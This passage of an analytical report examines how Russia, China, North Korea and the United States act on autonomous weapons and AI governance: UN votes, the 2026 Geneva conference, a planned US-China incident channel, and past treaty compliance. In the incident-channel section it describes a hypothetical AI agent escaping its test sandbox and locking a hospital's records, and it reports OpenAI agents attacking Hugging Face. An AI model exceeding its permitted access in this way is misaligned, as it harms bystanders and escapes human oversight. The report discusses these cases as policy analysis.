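Some states opposed to Russia have had doubts too. In 2024 Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in the vote on autonomous weapons, probably because they were thinking of their own defence against Russia. Of the six, only Poland was still abstaining by 2025.

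China has been less consistent at the summits on military AI, which governments hold outside the UN. In The Hague it endorsed a general call for responsible use, but in Seoul it did not endorse a more specific document. The Seoul text included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle that Xi Jinping affirmed when he met Joe Biden two months later. Beijing may therefore be more willing to make some promises directly to Washington than in a document drafted by American allies. Neither China nor the United States signed on at the summit in A Coruña, Spain. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

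### The reasons they give

In 2023, Russia's delegate said that the CCW's group of experts was the only suitable place to discuss autonomous weapons, and that discussing them in the General Assembly would undermine the group. He argued that such weapons can outperform a human operator and make fewer mistakes, and that existing international law already covers them. He said Russia opposed both a binding agreement and a moratorium.

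Russia's opposition to any new limit explains its behavior better than the choice of forum does. When the CCW considered negotiations in November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, though it should have cooperated if the forum had been the main problem.

Russia is open to some binding treaties on technology. PressAfrik reports that in October 2026 Russia put forward a resolution favouring a binding cybersecurity treaty built around national sovereignty. Such a treaty could strengthen a government's control over its own internet, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict Russia's army in the war it is fighting now.

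China accepts the idea of a ban but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a drone that its operator can recall would be allowed however it chooses its targets, and China could sign the ban while giving up almost nothing.

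Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". This ambiguity lets China avoid the criticism that Russia and the United States receive, while their opposition protects China's own weapons programme from a treaty.

North Korea's reasons mostly have to be inferred. It abstained in 2023 and has voted no since. AFP reports that in November 2026 it boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system, so it presumably doesn't want a limit on such weapons. It has also moved closer to Russia since 2023, and its votes may partly be in return for Russian support. The voting record doesn't show how much each motive matters.

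The United States objects mainly to international rules as such. It prefers each state to apply its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Guardian reporting summarised in *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny. In October 2026 American delegates also told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence".

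### The Geneva conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference every five years. The one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 gave them a chance to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. A group of experts had spent nearly three years preparing for such negotiations.

American and Russian opposition was already clear during the preparations. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in early September that diplomats doubted there would be a deal. At those talks, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. They removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, which many campaigners regard as the most important safeguard.

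On 22 October some 50 states, led by Ireland, called for a strict mandate. They wanted a group to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and then present a draft protocol, a separate agreement attached to the convention. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push to finish within a year. About 100 states supported new rules in some form. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument.

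On the opening morning, Russia demanded that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. No other state backed the demand, but the conference could not adopt its agenda without Russia's agreement. Formal proceedings stopped before noon, and the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve the dispute six hours later. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid public criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine.

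Russian objections led to the cancellation of several more formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates had little time left for the mandate and negotiated through the last night. They never reached their planned review of how members were carrying out the existing convention. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this "very unfortunate", Africanews reported.

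The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and bad faith, according to the Guardian's account of that night, relayed in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The same diplomats said the American delegation had looked for wording everybody could accept, though it would not commit to a binding treaty. American delegates said Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

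China, like many European states and Ukraine, expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. This was more encouraging than China's abstentions in New York. But nobody had yet agreed which weapons the protocol would cover or whether it would be binding, so China had not accepted any particular limit.

Russia was the most obstructive state in Geneva, but several American allies also opposed a binding treaty. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate, so they may have wanted the talks without committing to a binding result.

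The conference agreed that states would "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. In the meantime, states can keep building and using autonomous weapons, and Russia can still reject any text that emerges. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Thöni said the mandate would help determine which weapons states should ban and which they should regulate. Both had a professional interest in presenting the week as a success.

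### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them formally objects. This makes agreement difficult even when objections are rare. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Real objections are not independent, and some parties are more likely to object than others. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the military powers that have used the consensus rule to prevent progress.

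CCW members last restricted a type of weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on landmines. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Governments accept the consensus rule because it keeps the main military powers in the talks and ensures that no government can be outvoted on its national defence. North Korea is not a party to the convention, so it can't veto a protocol in Geneva and wouldn't be bound by one.

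States that want a treaty can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly can also vote to start negotiations, as it did in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The 163 votes for the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons would be more than enough to do this again, if those states were willing to go ahead without Russia and the United States.

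A treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the United States or China might still discourage other countries from buying such weapons and make their use less acceptable, but it would not restrain the armies most able to build them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in Geneva that governments don't need five years to negotiate a treaty because they can do it in 15 months. The nuclear ban took less than 15 months to negotiate, but its negotiators did not have to satisfy the nuclear-armed states.

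### Declarations and votes on civilian AI

China has signed most of the major declarations on civilian AI, including the one most relevant to severe risks. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration with the EU acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. Britain did not invite Russia. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign its ministerial statement, which went further and discussed thresholds for severe risk.

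At the Paris summit of February 2025, which had a broader agenda, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. By signing, China did not promise to restrict its frontier developers. Russia did not sign, and the United States and Britain refused to. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about national security, so its refusal wasn't a vote against AI safety.

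In New Delhi a year later, the United States, China and more than 80 other governments endorsed a declaration that called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary initiatives. The United States and China could both agree to it partly because it required so little of them.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China among its co-sponsors. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that 140 states supported the Chinese resolution.

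In August 2025 the Assembly again acted by consensus to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the panel is to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The panel cannot inspect a developer or stop a model's release, but the United States still voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

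The disagreement was more open in the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to the technology news site CNews, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and any transfer of responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view would help some large powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

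China's request for restrictions is useful evidence because its representatives made it publicly and other governments can hold them to it. But Fu's complaint about monopoly suggests that Beijing also wants better access to technology that Washington restricts. An international system that limited American export controls would serve that aim even if it didn't make models safer.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries. It could eventually adopt standards for testing dangerous models, and China would find it awkward to ignore standards agreed in Shanghai. However, the original proposal did not include inspections of frontier developers, and the United States might find it hard to trust an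 organisation that China founded and hosted.

Russia brought its own resolution to the UN in November 2026, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors. The 13-point draft supports the new scientific panel and global dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it also opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI and explicitly excludes military uses.

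The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with China, India and Brazil in favour. Russian reports, including one in Коммерсантъ, give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release, but it gives the same figure for a trade resolution, so one of the two may be a mistake. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

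Western governments gave reasons that had little to do with resisting limits on AI. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before proper discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such reasons as tricks to delay important decisions.

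The vote is a poor guide to which states would restrain AI, because the draft contains no specific limit on building or releasing a model. Its supporters mostly wanted wider access to the technology. Mexico voted yes but asked other states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to attend the next dialogue.

The exclusion of military AI particularly suits Russia, which can present itself as a supporter of UN governance without discussing the drones it uses in Ukraine. Three days before the vote, the Geneva conference had ended with a weaker mandate because of Russian objections.

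### What a vote can predict

A yes vote on a popular, non-binding text is much weaker evidence of whether a state will comply with a future treaty than a no vote is. Suppose, hypothetically, that an observer thinks a state is 50% likely to comply, and that 95% of states that would comply vote for a resolution on the subject, as do 85% of those that would not. A yes vote raises the estimate only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. A no vote lowers it to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%, because states that would not comply are three times as likely to vote no.

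Russia's record fits this reasoning. It said in 2023 that it opposed any binding agreement on autonomous weapons, voted accordingly for four years and then obstructed the Geneva conference. Its votes were a reliable guide to what it would do. US votes were less reliable over the same period because an election changed the government.

China's abstentions are harder to interpret. They gave no reason to expect that China would block the Geneva mandate, and it apparently didn't. But China risked little by being open to a protocol while Russia was likely to block a strict one. China's position will become clearer only if Russia and the United States drop their opposition, or if negotiators produce a text that would ban a weapon the Chinese army wants.

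A yes vote from North Korea can mean little. In October 2016 it voted in the First Committee to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, the only nuclear-armed state to do so. It took no part in the negotiations the following year, and in September 2017 it carried out its most powerful nuclear test. Its support for Russia's 2026 draft deserves similar caution. The draft requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and North Korea's security services are very unlikely to comply.

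Signing a binding treaty is stronger evidence of a state's intentions than a vote, though partly because of which states choose to sign. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein studied states that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain currency payments. Those states mostly complied, but she found that much of the difference between them and other states existed because they were more inclined to comply before they signed. If the same is true of AI, an agreement that is easy to join will attract states that don't intend to change their behaviour. Requiring inspections would deter some of them, and a government that accepted inspectors would give better evidence of its intentions than any vote in the table.

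## What the United States and China have agreed on AI risk

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They have also said that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and, according to an American official, other major military decisions. Neither government has agreed to slow the training of any model or to let the other inspect its laboratories.

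### The record since 2024

| Date and place | Commitment | Form | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | None beyond holding the talks | Separate summaries | Nothing |
| November 2024, Lima | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's written summary | Letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon |
| May 2026, Beijing | Hold government talks on AI | Chinese foreign ministry announcement | Holding no talks |
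| September 2026, Washington | Hold a dialogue, with the next session in November, and set up an incident channel | Separate written statements | Missing the November date, or never opening the channel |
| 10 November 2026, New York | Exchange methods for testing models before release | An American expectation, stated in a speech | Nothing firm enough to break |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | An American official's account on television | Launching a major operation with no person involved |

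President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. They then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, as Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University points out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*.

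The nuclear commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Either country can still use AI to watch for incoming missiles or advise a president on how to respond, so a mistaken AI warning could lead a person to order a launch. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach because governments keep their launch procedures secret. However, both governments put the principle in writing, which they have not done for the pledge in Shenzhen.

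Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the agreement but gives no agenda or date for the talks. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) described the visit's task as moving from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation.

The first session took place in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the dialogue and the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both have direct access to their leaders and meet regularly, which gives the dialogue some momentum. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and in September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months. China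 has cut off useful talks over an unrelated dispute before. It suspended climate talks in 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

### The two texts of September 2026

The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry published separate accounts of the September summit, which nearly match on AI. Both provide for a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but they use different terms. The Chinese account refers to a "China-US AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), while the American account refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

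The two governments differ over what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and its own text kept the usual term. The US wording could cause trouble later, because most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If a future agreement restricted "superintelligence", a government could claim that the agreement did not cover the software in an ordinary drone.

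A more serious problem is that the agreement does not define an incident. Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that officials at the talks before the summit discussed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that runaway AI agents were among the risks the hotline was meant to address. The final texts mention neither the national security threshold nor runaway agents. They also do not require either government to report anything, so a government could conceal a serious accident without breaking the agreement.

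China accepted a limited agreement with Washington without giving up its long-standing preference for broad, multilateral rules. A foreign journalist asked whether the bilateral channel was closer to American thinking. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*.

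### What Bessent expected from November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. They would also set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

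An exchange about testing could matter more for safety than the hotline. China's compulsory tests mostly check for forbidden content, so Chinese regulators could learn from American methods of checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the September texts did not mention testing, and Bessent was describing what he hoped would happen.

It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. There appears to be no public account of a meeting that day, and neither government is known to have announced a result. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their officials might count that as the promised exchange.

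The silence does not prove that the two governments missed the date. On the day of the September session, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was a report on trade with a single sentence about AI at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry identified the session as the first AI dialogue, according to a state television report carried by the financial site Wallstreetcn. But if the November session produced shared test methods or a definition of an incident, nobody outside the two governments can use them yet.

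### The pledge in Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen pledge in a CNBC interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving three versions of it:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

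The first version would restrict a drone that chooses its own targets, because choosing a target is a military decision. The last and narrowest version would allow a general to order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose whom to kill. Hardly any army would launch a major operation without a human order, so a government could keep this version of the pledge without changing anything.

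VOA, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency, as relayed by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The two leaders therefore likely discussed human control, but it is much less certain that Xi accepted any of Bessent's three versions.

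TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations are "major", how much human participation is enough or how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", but may not be exercising much judgement. Liao added that the Chinese army wants AI in order to decide faster than its enemies.

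American policy has not obviously changed either. Frudd reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. During the week of the Shenzhen meeting, American delegates in Geneva still would not commit to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The pledge also does not cover Russia. Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi together after their own meeting, but Bessent attributed the pledge only to Trump and Xi.

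### How an incident channel would work

A government can warn its rival about an accident only if it knows the accident happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably some technical staff to run the channel. Triolo also said the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

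The threshold for a warning could depend on the harm done or on how it happened. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could be enough. His threshold would give earlier warnings but many more of them, including some about break-ins that did no damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and says both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command.

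Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes the test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks its patient records. The hospital's staff can see that the intrusion came from a rented server in Virginia, but they can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal, an American spy or a program that nobody meant to release.

The hospital would probably report the attack before the American company did, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. The company might not yet know what its agent had done. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. The channel must therefore let Beijing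 ask Washington about an attack, as well as let Washington volunteer a warning.

Even after the company found out, the law might not ensure that Washington heard quickly. California generally treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The company would then normally have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if lives were in immediate danger. A federal rule requiring companies to send such reports directly to the people running the channel would close this gap.

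Once in contact, the two technical teams would need to exchange only limited information. The Americans could supply the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used and any accounts it created, and then make the company shut the agent down. The Chinese could confirm whether the intrusion had stopped. Neither team would need the model's weights or the company's full records.

Disclosing the flaw that let the agent in would be difficult. The hospital must know about the flaw to repair it, but if American hospitals use the same software, Chinese intelligence could use the warning to break into them. Washington might reasonably warn American hospitals first, though patients in Chengdu would have to wait. The two governments could agree in advance on how long such a delay may last.

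Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A spy agency could claim that its own operation was an accident.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the channel could still help. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents and a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks. A warning then lowers Beijing's estimate to (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 12.5%. If no warning comes, the estimate rises to (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 75%.

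The second figure shows how a channel could make a crisis worse. Beijing might take silence as guilt when the American company hadn't noticed its agent's escape. Better reporting inside the United States would reduce this danger. The Americans could also make a warning more convincing by revealing something an attacker would want to hide, such as a second way into the network that the hospital had not found.

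If a Chinese agent entered an American hospital's systems, the same steps would work only if the agent ran on its developer's servers. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a criminal in a third country could use one for the attack and leave Chinese officials with no record to share. Bessent has blamed AI-based attacks on Chinese models, so this case would probably come up often. Chinese officials could still use the channel to deny responsibility, but they would have little evidence to support them.

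Either government could also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements have not specified who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel run by technical staff who already know each other might survive a political quarrel better than one that depends on ministers.

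### A foundation or a ceiling

Xiao thinks the talks could go further. She argues that both countries increasingly recognise the importance of AI safety, and cites public remarks on the subject by the heads of American and Chinese AI companies. In her view, dialogue can help the two governments manage shared risks and avoid a crisis, though it can't end their rivalry.

Unofficial talks have already done some of the preparatory work. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai and discussed how to sort AI risks into levels, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), from CISS, Xiao's research centre at Tsinghua. They also worked on a common understanding of terms related to "loss of control". An incident channel needs shared terms like these, though neither government has to accept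 what unofficial experts work out.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is more doubtful. According to VOA, he said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

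McGuire and Sisson disagree less than they seem to. McGuire also thinks that talks could help each government understand the risks, and Sisson, who expected no breakthrough in November, said that even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. The record since May 2026 fits both views. The governments have moved from a promise to talk to a first session and a planned channel. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and the leaders still met as planned three days later, so contact has continued despite at least one dispute. But nothing the two governments have put in writing would yet require either country to change how it builds or tests a model.

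### Why neither government wants a slowdown

Beijing has rejected calls to slow AI development. At the White House in September, Xi said that the United States and China had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and manage it well, according to Zaobao. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that managing it well meant guarding against misuse and loss of control. Xi's wording allows for safety rules, but continued development is also a goal.

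Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), has proposed that the two countries adopt shared terms for AI risks without a shared industrial policy. CICIR is a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, so the idea may be acceptable to at least some Chinese officials. The governments could agree on what counts as loss of control and which incidents to report, while each decided for itself how fast to build AI. This would work for an incident channel or common safety tests but would not produce a limit on training.

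Many Chinese commentators also suspect that American safety arguments serve to preserve an American lead. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and expected further American controls.

American officials have given them reasons for suspicion. In the same interview as the Shenzhen pledge, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and called its leading laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". These statements show that Washington wants to keep its lead, but its concern about accidents may still be sincere.

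The effect of a slowdown on the American lead, which Trump puts at a year or more, would depend on its design. If both countries stopped training more capable models on the same day, China would stay that far behind, which is what Chinese commentators fear. If they instead capped models at today's American level, China could keep working until it caught up. American officials would probably object to that. A compromise might let China close part of the gap or give it something else in return, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

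Washington has refused most of the limits it might have offered. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. After Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

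Washington has not publicly offered a mutual slowdown, so Beijing has not had to respond to one. China's rejection of calls to slow down is good evidence that it won't do so alone, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond if the United States offered to accept the same limit and let Chinese inspectors check US compliance.

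## How the three states treated earlier treaties on dangerous technology

The Soviet Union, Russia and North Korea have all secretly broken agreements on weapons of mass destruction. Chinese companies broke a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, then largely stopped. But Russia complied for years with a limit on nuclear weapons that American inspectors could check, and China tightened its law on gene editing without any treaty. Compliance depended more on how burdensome the rule was for the state, and what happened if it was caught cheating, than on whether it had signed a treaty.

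### How well treaties work in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence. They reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these gave enough detail for their results to be combined, and they covered 53 treaties.

The treaties had very different aims, such as less child labour or more trade, so the researchers made the results comparable by converting each one into a Z-statistic. Z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a treaty seems to prevent 200 deaths a year with a standard error of 100, Z is 2. It is also 2 if a treaty seems to raise trade by 4% with a standard error of 2%. Chance alone would rarely produce a value that high. A higher Z means stronger evidence that a treaty had an effect,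 but not necessarily that it did more good.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had no significant effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help these other treaties. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. According to Hoffman's account on the website Democracy Without Borders, researchers found the largest effects at signing, much smaller ones at ratification, and none by the time a treaty came into force.

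This weakens the hope that an AI treaty would work just because China had signed it, but it doesn't prove that inspections are useless. Governments may insist on inspections mainly where they expect cheating, which would make inspected treaties look worse than they are. The study also left out agreements between only two countries, so its results don't directly apply to US-Russian arms control or a deal between Washington and Beijing. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty. The amount of ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere has fallen by about 15% since 1994.

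Individual cases can show why a state complied or cheated. Each of the five cases below involves a rule on a dangerous technology that applied to one of the three states or to the Soviet Union, whose treaty obligations Russia inherited. In each case, someone in that state had a reason to break the rule, and enough evidence has come out to judge the result. The cases differ in how easily outsiders could detect a violation. They are not a random sample, and they probably include too many violations, because compliance attracts less attention.

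### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was unilaterally ending its offensive biological weapons programme. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it has banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons since 1975. Britain's draft provided for inspections, but Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the text the Americans and Soviets negotiated left them out. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

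At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Genetic engineering raised the prospect of germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics, and without inspections there was little risk of discovery. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The facilities could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

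Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. They got firm evidence only in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. The Soviet government answered their protest with a false denial. According to a presentation published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, the deputy foreign minister told the official who delivered the draft denial that he knew "none of what is written here is true".

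American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised access to military sites, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. American and European money helped convert many of the civilian facilities and open them to outsiders, but three defence ministry laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Russia says it has no such programme, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*.

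This case supports the objection to Western restraint better than the other four. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union built more. But this put the United States in less danger than it might seem, because it still had nuclear weapons and Leitenberg found no evidence that Soviet biological weapons could reach the American mainland outside Alaska. They threatened Europe and China instead.

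The Soviet Union also had no way to confirm that the American programme had ended. The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to cheat. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of his book with Raymond Zilinskas, says the false reports may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. In either case, a state has little reason to hold back if it can't verify that its rival is doing so.

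### North Korea's entry into and exit from the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all members except the five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had offered it power reactors in return. It was supposed to accept inspections within 18 months but took more than six years.

North Korea had declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but chemical analysis of samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors soon indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the treaty.

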